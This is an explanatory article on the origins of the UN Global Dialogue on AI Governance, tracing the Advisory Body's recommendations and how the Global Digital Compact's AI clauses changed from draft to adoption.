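# From "Governing AI for Humanity" to the Global Digital Compact: Origins of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

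## The bodies, the documents and how the UN negotiates

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly United Nations meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 through *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Participants can compare practice there, but the Dialogue has no power to make rules. Each session lasts up to two days and excludes military uses of AI. The two co-chairs write a summary afterwards. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The next is due in New York in May 2027.

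Governments promised such a meeting on 22 September 2024, eleven months before they created it, in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (the Compact), an agreement among member states on digital technology. In the same paragraph, they promised an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel). Three days earlier, the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body), a group of 39 experts, had published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The report also recommended a scientific panel and a new "policy dialogue" on AI governance at the UN, the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) reported at the time.

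The two ambassadors drafting the Compact already listed a global dialogue on AI governance among its proposals when they presented their first text on 5 April 2024. The usual account, in which the experts recommended the dialogue and governments then agreed to it, is also unlikely because only three days separated the experts' final report from the Compact's adoption. The experts may still have influenced the draft through their interim report of December 2023. One of the two ambassadors, Chola Milambo of Zambia, told the April meeting that the AI proposals drew on the Advisory Body's "ongoing work", a General Assembly resolution about AI, and comments from governments and others. His remark comes from the machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024), which has many small errors, though this passage is clear enough.

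### The experts

António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, first announced an advisory body on AI in his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. He wanted it to include member states, UN entities, companies, universities and civil society groups. It could guide him and the international community, and serve as a forum for sharing good practice and exchanging views on AI standards. The proposed forum looks much like the later Dialogue, and Guterres described it three years before the Advisory Body met and more than a year before anyone at the UN proposed the Compact.

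The body that he launched on 26 October 2023 was narrower, and states had no seats in it. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, the UN picked 39 members from 33 countries out of more than 2,000 nominations, and they served in their personal capacity, not as representatives of an employer or a government. Several members nonetheless had government ties. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and officials or advisers from Germany, Brazil, Singapore and Kenya, as well as executives of Google, Microsoft, Sony and OpenAI. Carme Artigas, the Spanish secretary of state, and James Manyika of Google chaired the group together.

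The Advisory Body described its final report as a majority consensus and did not expect any member to endorse every point. The report's recommendations are not binding. They go to the Secretary-General, who can urge governments to consider them. The experts could not submit a draft resolution themselves, because only a member state or the President of the General Assembly can formally do so, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' handbook on the Assembly.

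At the launch, Guterres said in *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity* that the experts' recommendations would feed into the negotiations on the Compact. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Launch of AI advisory body for international governance of artificial intelligence*, preliminary recommendations were due by the end of 2023 and final ones by summer 2024. The experts met the first deadline, but their final report came out late, one day before the President of the Assembly submitted the finished agreement for adoption.

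### The Compact and its legal status

Guterres proposed the Compact in *Our Common Agenda*, a 2021 report that responded to a declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary. In that declaration, governments had promised, among other things, to improve digital cooperation. He suggested that they agree on the Compact at a Summit of the Future in September 2024. The Compact covers far more than AI. Its first four objectives concern internet access and skills, the digital economy, safety and human rights online, and data, and the fifth concerns AI.

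The Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, the summit's main outcome document, which the Assembly adopted as resolution 79/1. According to UNRIC's *Pact for the Future*, different pairs of ambassadors negotiated the parts in parallel: Germany and Namibia led on the Pact, Sweden and Zambia on the Compact, and Jamaica and the Netherlands on a second annex about future generations.

The Pact and the Compact are political commitments, though their numbered actions and many sentences beginning "We commit" can make them look like treaties. No state had to ratify them, and Assembly resolutions do not bind member states, except for decisions about payments to the UN's regular and peacekeeping budgets. When social media posts claimed that the Pact would end national sovereignty, Atkinson (2024), in *No, nations aren't ceding sovereignty by signing UN's Pact for the Future*, rated the claim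 false for the Australian news agency AAP and called the Pact a broad, non-binding agreement.

Such a text is non-binding, but it still has force inside the UN because the Assembly can use it to assign tasks to the UN Secretariat and set up new bodies. The Assembly itself can arrange a UN meeting it has promised, but it depends on each government to fulfil a promise to connect every school to the internet.

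Even so, the Compact only committed governments to "initiate" a Dialogue alongside existing UN conferences. They left the modalities (who takes part, when and where the Dialogue meets, and what it produces) to a further negotiation the following year. They also gave the experts little credit. The Compact's AI section mentions the Advisory Body only once, in connection with a possible fund to help poorer countries build AI capacity rather than with the Dialogue or the Panel.

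### From mandate to adoption

A negotiation of this kind needs a mandate, which is an Assembly decision calling for talks on a subject. The mandate for the Compact was decision 77/568, in which the Assembly asked for open, transparent and inclusive consultations among governments.

The President of the Assembly appoints co-facilitators, usually two ambassadors, to draft the text and lead the talks. The Compact had two pairs. The ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden took on the task in October 2022 and held a first round of consultations from January to June 2023, according to the process record on the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* page. Their session on 25 May 2023, five months before the Advisory Body existed, covered AI and other emerging technologies. Zambia then replaced Rwanda. Dennis Francis (2023), then President of the Assembly, confirmed in a letter that he had appointed Anna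 Karin Eneström of Sweden and Milambo of Zambia on 10 October 2023. A page by Digital Watch, a digital policy observatory, names Rwanda and Zambia instead. This must be a mistake, since Eneström and Milambo chaired the April 2024 meeting.

The co-facilitators gather views before they start writing. In March 2024, governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups sent more than 160 comments on an outline of the Compact, according to *Global Digital Compact 'zero draft'* (2024), a set of UNCTAD slides for a UN commission in Geneva. The co-facilitators then write the zero draft, the first full negotiating text, which nobody has yet agreed to. The Compact's zero draft was 13 pages long (IISD, 2024).

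In the readings that follow, delegations go through the draft section by section and propose additions, deletions and replacements. Eneström and Milambo planned to start on 12 April, but the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, asked for more time to consult capitals. The bloc seems to have been given that time, since by 17 April the UNCTAD slides listed 2 May as the starting date.

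Most of this work happens in informal meetings, which cannot take decisions. The least formal kind, which diplomats call "informal informals", have no interpreters and leave no record. As a result, researchers can compare drafts of the Compact to see that a phrase changed, but often cannot tell which government wanted the change.

After a round of talks, the co-facilitators issue a revised draft, labelled Rev.1, then Rev.2 and so on. When delegations cannot settle on new wording, they often fall back on what diplomats call "agreed language", phrases the Assembly has accepted in earlier resolutions.

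Once a deal looks close, the co-facilitators place the text under a silence procedure. They set a deadline, and the text counts as agreed if no state objects before it passes. The delay gives diplomats time to get final approval from their governments. The Assembly wrote out the steps in unusual detail during the pandemic, in the UN General Assembly's *Step-by-Step process for consideration of draft decisions/resolutions* (2020):

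1. The President circulates the draft by letter and allows at least 72 hours for objections.
2. A state that objects writes back to the President before the deadline.
3. The President informs all members that a state has broken the silence, and may send the draft back for further consultations.
4. A revised draft can go through another round of silence.

During the emergency, the Assembly could not hold votes, so those rules let it adopt a resolution by silence alone. In normal times, silence only settles the wording, and the Assembly still has to adopt the text at a formal meeting.

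The silence procedure gives every government, large or small, some leverage over every sentence, because one objection can reopen the talks. It probably also pulls texts towards wording that no government strongly opposes, which is one reason to read the earlier drafts of the Compact as well as the final version. More than ten states broke silence on the Compact, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*.

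The last step is for the General Assembly to adopt the text. The President of the Assembly submitted the Pact and its annexes in a draft resolution dated 20 September 2024 (UN General Assembly, *The Pact for the Future*, 2024). The Assembly's default is to adopt a draft without a vote, though any state can ask for one. The UN General Assembly's record of *The Pact for the Future* (2024) lists the resolution as adopted without a vote on 22 September. Diplomats call this consensus. It is weaker than unanimity, which would require every state present to vote the same way, and a government can join a consensus while disliking parts of the text.

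### Timeline

The UN's *Global Digital Compact* drafts page lists the zero draft and three numbered revisions. The months given for 2020 and 2021 come from the list of documents in the UN's *An Open, Safe & Secure Digital Future for All*.

- May 2020: Guterres issues the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, with the first plan for an advisory body on AI.
- September 2021: Guterres proposes the Compact in *Our Common Agenda*.
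- 26 October 2023: Guterres launches the Advisory Body.
- 21 December 2023: the Advisory Body publishes its interim report.
- 1 April 2024: the co-facilitators circulate the zero draft of the Compact.
- 15 May 2024: Rev.1.
- 26 June 2024: Rev.2.
- 11 July 2024: Rev.3.
- 19 September 2024: the Advisory Body publishes its final report.
- 22 September 2024: the General Assembly adopts the Pact for the Future, with the Compact as an annex.

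In the ten weeks between Rev.3 and adoption, the co-facilitators held an online meeting for companies, researchers and civil society groups on 22 August. When a new session of the Assembly began, the UN General Assembly's *Co-facilitators and Co-chairs for the intergovernmental processes* again listed Eneström and Milambo, with an appointment date of 10 September. Consultations on the Compact were therefore still formally open twelve days before its adoption and nine days before the final report appeared.

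### Other UN bodies with a stake

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, works on technical standards for AI and runs the AI for Good summit in Geneva. The Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue alongside that summit. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, is responsible for the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which governments cite in the Compact, and it trains officials in the subject. Both agencies were active on AI before governments promised a Dialogue. At the April 2024 meeting, some speakers warned against new mechanisms that would duplicate existing ones.

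The Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, was involved in both the experts' work and the Compact. (His title is now Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies, as in Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).) Gill was one of the 39 members of the Advisory Body. His office coordinated the body's creation, according to ITU, and housed its secretariat, according to the UN's launch notice, which the blog Stephen's Lighthouse reposted. The same office launched the public consultation on the Compact, which ran until 30 April 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*. In the Compact, governments asked Guterres to propose a new office that would build on Gill's. Ideas could therefore pass in either direction between the experts and the negotiators before a report was published.

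## What the experts recommended, and the agency they decided against

The negotiators could not have used the experts' final report when they wrote the zero draft, but they could have read the interim one. In the UN AI Advisory Body's *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023), which came out eight weeks after the group's launch, the experts listed seven functions that international AI governance should perform. They ordered them by "institutional hardness", from gathering evidence to enforcing rules:

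1. Assess regularly where AI is heading and how it could affect societies.
2. Make national and regional rules compatible, through a Global AI Governance Framework that states would endorse at the UN.
3. Develop and harmonise standards and methods for managing safety and risk.
4. Help people put AI to economic and social use, for example with rules on liability and on testing across borders.
5. Cooperate on talent, computing power, data and open models.
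6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses.
7. Hold states and companies to agreed norms, some of which might have to be legally binding.

The experts left open which institution should carry out these tasks. They wrote that one body or a network of bodies could do so, and that they would look at the options in the next phase of their work. But they were already leaning towards a new structure. Elsewhere in the interim report they called for a "new organizational structure" to coordinate and supervise, and the United Nations press release *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023) presented the functions as tasks for "a potential institution".

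None of the seven functions is a dialogue, but the experts also split the functions into 15 narrower tasks in a table. The closest match there is bringing stakeholders together regularly to compare AI policies, agree on vocabulary and learn from each other, which the experts thought could be set up within 6 to 12 months. The Dialogue now does much of this, but the experts did not describe a meeting of governments at the UN, or say where and how often people would meet.

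The interim report contains a much clearer precedent for the Panel than for the Dialogue. Under the first function, the experts described an independent, expert-led process modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. It would report about every six months. Anyone drafting the Compact in early 2024 could therefore have taken the outline of a scientific panel from the interim report, but the report made only a general case for regular meetings. It may still have encouraged the idea of a dialogue, though it is weak evidence that the experts came up with it.

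### Who was missing from existing efforts

Nine months later, the UN's AI Advisory Body argued for UN action by pointing to gaps in existing AI governance, above all the number of countries left out. It examined participation in seven international initiatives outside the UN: the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20 (both 2019), a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024). Seven countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) were party to all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were party to none.

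| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 |

The first number could not have been higher than seven, because the sample included a G7 ministers' statement that only the G7's seven members could join. The 118 is more informative, but it also depends on how the experts counted. They left out UN instruments, including UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, and they did not count a country just because it belonged to the European Union or the African Union. Several of the initiatives are also open to countries that were not among the founders, but the experts doubted that enough would join fast enough to keep up with AI.

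They also found the summits an unsteady basis for cooperation. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley declaration but not the Seoul statement six months later, while Mexico and New Zealand did the opposite. They thought the UN could offer a "stable home" for discussion alongside the summits, with every country included from the start.

### The policy dialogue

Recommendation 2 was to start a policy dialogue on AI governance, for governments and other stakeholders, twice a year in the margins of existing UN meetings. The Advisory Body gave it four purposes:

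- Participants would share good practice that supports development and human rights, covering both opportunities and risks.
- They would work towards a common understanding of how companies and public bodies should put governance measures into effect, so that rules in different countries fit together better.
- They would voluntarily share significant AI incidents that had stretched or exceeded the capacity of state agencies to respond.
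- They would discuss the reports of the scientific panel, "as appropriate".

The experts proposed a dialogue with no power to adopt rules. They wrote that global governance of every aspect of AI was "impossible and undesirable" because states have diverging interests and priorities. But they hoped that regular meetings would build relationships and lines of communication for a crisis, and might eventually lead to new norms and agreements.

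The dialogue could begin alongside meetings in New York, such as the General Assembly, and in Geneva and cities in the global South. One of the two yearly meetings could focus on opportunities and the other on risks. In each session, governments would lead one part on national approaches, and a second part would draw on outside expertise, mainly from technology companies and civil society. The experts suggested a broad agenda that could include child protection, AI's effect on the climate, and definitions of common terms.

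"Governing AI for Humanity" left open how governments would take part in the dialogue. All member states could participate, a smaller, regionally balanced group with rotating members could meet for more focused discussion, or the format could change with the agenda item. The rotating group is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report's argument. If the main problem is that 118 countries are missing from the discussion, leaving most governments out of some sessions would bring back part of that problem.

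The dialogue looks slightly more ambitious in its details than in its four purposes. The experts suggested side workshops on contested subjects: whether to limit open-source releases of the most advanced AI, when an incident is serious enough to report, and how competition law could address the power of technology companies. In a footnote, they added that the meetings could be used to debate stricter rules, such as a ban on developing AI systems that nobody can control or contain, or a requirement that the consequences of an AI system always be traceable to someone legally responsible.

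### How the panel would feed the dialogue

Recommendation 1 was for an independent scientific panel of experts serving in their personal capacity, as the members of the Advisory Body did. It could start with 30 to 50 members, chosen from people nominated by governments or by themselves, and run for an initial three to five years. The panel would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, quarterly digests on uses of AI for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and extra reports when a new risk or a serious gap in governance appeared. It would not necessarily do its own research.

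The annual survey of risks would help set the agenda of the policy dialogue, where governments would discuss the findings. The experts compared this to the relationship between the IPCC and the UN's climate conferences. They credited the IPCC with giving governments a shared body of knowledge and so steering the conferences towards concrete decisions.

The comparison fits the panel better than the dialogue. At the climate conferences, the parties to a treaty negotiate decisions under it, so a scientific finding can lead to a formal commitment. The policy dialogue would have had no treaty, so governments could have heard the panel's warnings there but would have had to act on them elsewhere.

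The remaining recommendations covered standards, resources and staff:

- **Recommendation 3, an AI standards exchange:** standards bodies, companies, civil society and members of the panel would keep a register of definitions and standards and look for gaps.
- **Recommendation 4, a capacity development network:** linked training centres would offer expertise, computing power and data, and teach public officials about AI governance.
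- **Recommendation 5, a global fund for AI:** public and private donors would help countries that cannot afford computing power, data or models. The experts put the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind.
- **Recommendation 6, a global AI data framework:** a body such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law would start work on common principles and model agreements for training data.
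- **Recommendation 7, an AI office in the UN Secretariat:** a small staff reporting to the Secretary-General would support the other proposals, including the panel and the dialogue.

Governments committed themselves to versions of only the first two in the Compact's paragraph on the Panel and the Dialogue.

### Objections from Washington and from a human rights lawyer

The United States had objected to most of these ideas before the experts finished writing. In feedback on the UN AI Advisory Body's interim report, written after the Assembly's AI resolution of 21 March 2024, the US government called proposals for any new UN processes, panels or funds "premature". It argued that existing UN agencies should deal with AI in their own fields, because the risks and benefits depend on how people use the technology. The UN's food agency, for example, could study AI and food security.

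It argued against a panel on the grounds that the IPCC had succeeded because a good deal of evidence and agreement on climate change already existed. AI researchers, by contrast, disagreed even about what kind of evidence could support a claim about AI's future, so a panel's report would reflect the intuitions of whichever experts the UN picked.

Under the mandate the experts wrote, the panel's annual report would identify areas of agreement and areas that need more research, so it could describe a dispute without settling it. The experts also credited the IPCC's process with building a shared understanding of climate change, whereas the Americans treated that understanding as a precondition. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about consensus. The worry about selection is harder to address, because researchers from rival camps would still have to trust the choice of members.

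Commenting on the dialogue, the US government suggested that existing gatherings, such as the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on internet policy, could host talks on making AI rules compatible. The experts replied briefly that no UN dialogue on AI governance had a standing mandate, and they listed the Forum among the places where extra discussion could happen. They did not explain why governments could not give the Forum such a mandate.

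The US government also asked the experts to make clear that their report was analysis, not a recommendation for action in upcoming UN negotiations. They did not do so. The final report described the Compact as a "policy window" in which states could set up AI governance processes open to the whole world, although by then little time was left to do this.

David Kaye, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, criticized the interim report from the opposite direction, arguing that its recommendations did not match the problems it identified. In *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, Kaye (2024) observed that the experts had begun with the concentration of power in a few companies and states but had then put much of their effort into making national rules compatible. Compatible rules are convenient for multinational companies, but a country might have good reasons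 to regulate AI in its own way. He was also surprised that the experts had mentioned neither competition law nor the UN's human rights office, and he wanted civil society groups to have a meaningful role in any new forum, including the chance to chair it.

The final report addressed some of these points. It mentions the human rights office several times, for example as a source of staff for the AI office. The experts included competition law as a possible workshop topic but left antitrust policy itself to national and regional authorities. They defended compatible rules as a way to stop countries from competing for business by lowering their safety standards. That is a good argument for common minimum standards, but it does not show that countries need similar rules above the minimum. Civil society would get a portion of each dialogue session, but the report does not mention a role for it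 as chair.

Kaye had also wondered whether the experts would follow their ideas to their logical conclusions or hold back because the most powerful players in AI would resist. The proposal for an international AI agency is the best test of this.

### The agency

On 12 June 2023, the Secretary-General himself told reporters that he would be "favorable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons (Xinhua, *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body*, 2023). Some AI executives had already proposed such a watchdog, according to *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (Inquirer Business, 2023). His prepared remarks, *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity* (Guterres, 2023), do not mention the idea, so he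 probably raised it in answer to a question.

In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, delivered a month later on 18 July, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity to help govern AI. This time he named three possible models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the IPCC. The choice between them matters because the IAEA carries out inspections, while the IPCC only reports. He said the new entity would "establish and administer internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance", which suggests that he had more than a scientific panel in mind.

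The experts' terms of reference then allowed their second report to include detailed recommendations on the "functions, form, and timelines" of a new international agency for AI. But when Guterres launched the group that October, he did not mention an agency. He said he had called for a global "conversation" on AI governance involving many disciplines and stakeholders, an idea closer to the later Dialogue.

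The UN's AI Advisory Body decided not to recommend an agency for the time being. During the consultations, the experts wrote, it became clear that nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. The experts wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year. Feedback on the interim report had also convinced them that states would first have to accept treaty obligations, because inspectors would need agreed rules to check compliance.

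Some of the international and civil society organisations that responded to the consultations asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth". The group's members may also have disagreed. The final report records a majority consensus but does not break down views on this question, so readers cannot tell how many of the 39 members would have preferred an agency. Guterres welcomed the report in *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board’s Report ‘a Crucial Milestone’*.

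### Why the usual models fit badly

The experts also examined the institutions that people most often suggest as models. The IAEA helps states use nuclear energy peacefully, and in return they accept checks that they are not building weapons. These checks are feasible because nuclear energy depends on specific materials, which are unevenly distributed and largely controlled by states. AI has a much wider range of uses, and private companies hold many of its most powerful capabilities. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and the experts expected AI weapons to be neither. Guterres had similarly told the Security Council that people can move AI tools around the world "leaving very little trace".

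The nuclear comparison may be somewhat stronger than the experts suggested. In the same report, they wrote that even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to acquire advanced computing power, and that the most advanced AI systems were becoming more expensive. An inspector might be able to track such a scarce and costly input. Tracking it would help only with the largest systems, and only until cheaper ones became as capable.

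The experts admired how the members of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, pool money, talent and equipment. But they thought AI needed a more distributed approach than experimental physics, so their capacity network would link centres in different regions.

ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, shows that countries can agree on detailed safety standards and enforce them by restricting access to their markets. But aviation is an established technology with national regulators, and officials can easily tell civilian aircraft from military ones. Civilian and military uses of general-purpose AI are harder to separate. The experts also pointed to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering without a treaty. Its members review each other, and countries that fail to comply damage their reputations. A similar body for AI could be a middle option between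 a dialogue and an agency, but the experts did not recommend one.

### What could reopen the question

The Advisory Body named several developments that could justify a stronger institution: the prospect of AI systems that people cannot control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state, and any sign of "superintelligence", which the experts did not see in the systems of 2024. Governments might also need a global mechanism if they agreed on "red lines" for AI and wanted to enforce them.

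An agency could then set safety standards, monitor systems that might threaten international peace or cause grave human rights abuses, investigate incidents, verify that states were meeting their obligations, and coordinate emergency responses. These tasks closely resemble the two hardest functions in the interim report, so the experts had postponed those functions rather than abandoned them.

The experts left the thresholds vague, with no measurements attached, and did not assign anyone to declare that AI had crossed one. They suggested that the scientific panel commission research on the question for its quarterly digests, and left it to member states to decide whether to begin a formal process.

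The experts acknowledged that AI systems are so fast, autonomous and opaque that governments might react too late if they waited for a threat to appear. As a safeguard, they proposed continued scientific assessment and policy dialogue, so that no threat would take the world by surprise. Over time, governments could use the dialogue to tell each other about AI incidents, much as they report nuclear safety problems through the IAEA and disease outbreaks through the World Health Organization.

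This might give governments earlier warning, but it would not give them a quick way to respond. Sharing incidents would be voluntary, and a government or company would have a reason to hide an embarrassing failure. An agency would also take time to build. In its interim report, the UN AI Advisory Body had estimated that enforcement, emergency response and verification would each take about 36 months to set up.

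## How the commitment changed from draft to draft

Eneström and Milambo, the Compact's two co-facilitators, proposed a global dialogue on AI governance in the zero draft, and did not propose an AI agency in any draft. The idea of a dialogue survived until adoption, but almost everything else about it changed, including who would attend, how often they would meet and what they would try to achieve.

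| Text (2024) | Name | Participants | Frequency | Place | Task | Link to the Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | Global dialogue on AI governance | Outside experts and government AI safety institutes | Annual | Not stated | Make safety and governance frameworks compatible, promote safety standards, share good practice | None |
| Rev.1, 15 May | International Contact Group on AI Governance | Government experts, with other groups in support | Annual | In the margins of major UN meetings | Build shared understanding of governance, risk and safety frameworks | None |
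| Rev.2, 26 June | Annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Member states, with input from other groups | Annual | Possibly in the margins of major UN meetings and AI for Good | Build shared understanding and best practice | The Panel's reports "would" inform it |
| Rev.3, 11 July | Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments and all relevant stakeholders | Not stated | In the margins of existing UN meetings | Not stated | The Panel's work "could" inform it |
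| Adopted text, 22 September | Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments and all relevant stakeholders | Not stated | In the margins of existing UN meetings | Not stated | None |

### From safety experts to all governments

Paragraph 49(b) of the United Nations zero draft described the dialogue as a meeting of specialists from civil society, universities, the technical community, companies and "government AI safety institutes or other equivalent offices". Such institutes test advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and only a handful of countries had one in April 2024. The participants would promote standards on non-military AI safety from the AI safety summits, so the UN meeting would have built on a process that had left most countries out. Diplomats had no obvious place in the meeting, and the foundation ICT4Peace complained in its comments that the draft contained no recommendations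 for intergovernmental forums.

In Rev.1, the United Nations text of 15 May, the co-facilitators replaced the dialogue with an International Contact Group on AI Governance (paragraph 53(b)). Government officials responsible for AI safety and governance would meet once a year "in the margins of relevant major UN conferences and meetings". Companies, researchers and civil society groups would no longer take part in the meetings, but would support the officials' work through separate events, including the ITU's AI for Good summit. The subject of the meetings hardly changed, and Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* treated the Contact Group as the same proposal under a new name.

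Six weeks later, the co-facilitators returned to the word "dialogue" in paragraph 54(b) of the UN's Rev.2 draft and opened the meeting to member states in general, not just their AI specialists. Other groups could still only offer "inputs". The draft made AI for Good a possible venue and was the first to have the Panel's reports inform the discussion.

Rev.2 also dropped safety from the clause. The word "safety" appears four times in the zero draft's version and three times in Rev.1's, but never from Rev.2 onwards. Participants would now share "emerging best practices on AI governance", which could mean anything from testing dangerous systems to buying software for a ministry. The broader wording made the dialogue relevant to countries without advanced AI companies, but it also meant a session could be held without discussing the risks that had dominated the first version.

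In paragraph 55(b) of the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), the co-facilitators restored the other stakeholders as participants and deleted "annual", the reference to AI for Good and the statement of the Dialogue's purpose. Some of that purpose reappears in paragraph 54(b) as a general promise to make approaches to AI governance compatible by "sharing best practices and promoting common understanding", but the draft did not assign that task to the Dialogue.

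Rev.3 was firmer than Rev.2 about the venue. In Rev.2 the dialogue "could" take place alongside major UN meetings, whereas in Rev.3 it "will" take place alongside "existing" ones. This wording ruled out a new stand-alone conference, at least on paper.

ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* reproduces the adopted clause, paragraph 56(b). The clause's only substantive difference from Rev.3 is that it no longer links the Dialogue to the Panel. Governments promised both without saying that one should inform the other, though they could still discuss the Panel's findings at the Dialogue. The Advisory Body had compared the two to the IPCC and the UN climate conferences, but the adopted clause does not reflect that design.

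### Leaving the details for later

From the zero draft onwards, the co-facilitators left the dialogue's modalities to another negotiation during the Assembly's 79th session, which ran until September 2025. Later text was more specific about who would control that negotiation. In the zero draft, new co-facilitators would draft terms for the Panel and identify modalities for the dialogue "in consultation with relevant stakeholders". In Rev.3 and paragraph 57 of the Compact, the new co-facilitators, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, would do this "through an intergovernmental process" and also consult other stakeholders.

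Wainaina and Marani (2024) welcomed this arrangement in *A New Era In Digital Governance*, a commentary written shortly before the summit. They thought it involved governments strongly in setting up both bodies, and that the bodies could give every country political space to express its views. The drawback was that governments had agreed to so little that a state could accept paragraph 56(b) in September 2024 and still argue the next year for a short meeting with no influence.

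The Assembly created both bodies in a resolution that the United Nations' *Pacto Digital Global* dates to 26 August 2025. The resolution restored two of the deleted features, yearly meetings and the connection with AI for Good.

### The Panel loses its early warnings

The Panel's role narrowed in much the same way. Under paragraph 49(a) of the United Nations zero draft, it would report every six months and, "as necessary, provide early warning". It would also help develop common definitions and methods for assessing AI, and support academic partnerships.

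In Rev.1 the co-facilitators widened the Panel's subject from AI to emerging technologies in general, and removed the six-month interval and the early warnings. In Rev.2 they returned to AI alone and added annual reports and a requirement for balanced geographic representation. In Rev.3 they removed all mention of reports. The Panel would "promote scientific understanding" by assessing impacts, risks and opportunities, drawing on existing research networks. The adopted paragraph 56(a) is almost identical, except that it moves "Independent" into the Panel's name.

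In their final report, the experts went on to recommend that the panel issue regular reports and extra ones on new risks. This makes their panel closer to the one in the zero draft than to the one governments promised three days later.

### The fund loses its money

The AI fund fared worse than either the Panel or the Dialogue. In the zero draft, the co-facilitators asked the Secretary-General to set up a Global Fund for AI and Emerging Technologies for Sustainable Development, which would pay for data sets, computing capacity, training and AI projects. It would launch in 2025 with a target of $100 million in voluntary contributions, well below what the Advisory Body later said was necessary.

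Rev.1 kept the sum. Rev.2 kept a fund but removed the sum and the launch date, and asked the Secretary-General to report on progress within 12 months. Rev.3 removed the fund and only invited the Secretary-General to develop "innovative financing options" for building AI capacity in developing countries.

Paragraph 63 of the Compact goes slightly further than Rev.3. Governments "request" the options instead of inviting them, and say the options should take into account the Advisory Body's recommendations on a global fund. But governments also added the word "voluntary" and insisted that the options complement existing UN funding mechanisms.

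The Secretary-General answered the request in a report to the Assembly. According to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, he outlined three ways to raise money for a fund: large technology platforms could donate perhaps 0.01 to 0.05 percent of certain transactions, cryptocurrency exchanges could contribute, or development banks could co-finance projects. The Assembly was due to consider these options in the same year that the zero draft had set as its target for launching the fund.

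The co-facilitators showed the same caution in describing the UN's role in AI governance, calling it "central" in the zero draft, "vital" in Rev.1, "critical" in Rev.2 and "important" in Rev.3. In the zero draft, states would "commit to adhere" to UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, but by Rev.2 they would only take it into account.

### The unpublished drafts of the summer

Negotiations continued after Rev.3, the last draft on the UN's drafts page. The deadline for objections to Rev.3 was 16 July, according to Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), and states did object. DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024), a post by an internet research group, explains that negotiators reopen only the passages to which a state has objected. The AI clauses changed after Rev.3, so if negotiators followed that rule, at least one government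 must have objected to something in them.

The co-facilitators issued Rev.4 on 27 August, and unofficial copies spread the next day. Alexander (2024) circulated it on a mailing list run by ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, and noted that it still included the AI panel and the "annual dialogue". "Annual" was probably a slip, since the word appears in neither Rev.3 nor the adopted text. *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024), from the German domain registry DENIC, described Rev.4 as only slightly different from Rev.3. States broke the silence again before the deadline on 29 August, mainly over human rights and internet shutdowns.

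Another version followed on 6 September, and the co-facilitators sent it to the President of the Assembly, according to *Latest on GDC* (Alexander, 2024). In the same email thread, Justin Fair of the US State Department wrote that only two paragraphs had changed since Rev.4. Another subscriber said the changes were to a passage on internet shutdowns and one word in paragraph 31(f), so neither was in the AI section. Fair added that most delegations did not want to reopen the Compact and were concentrating on the Pact for the Future.

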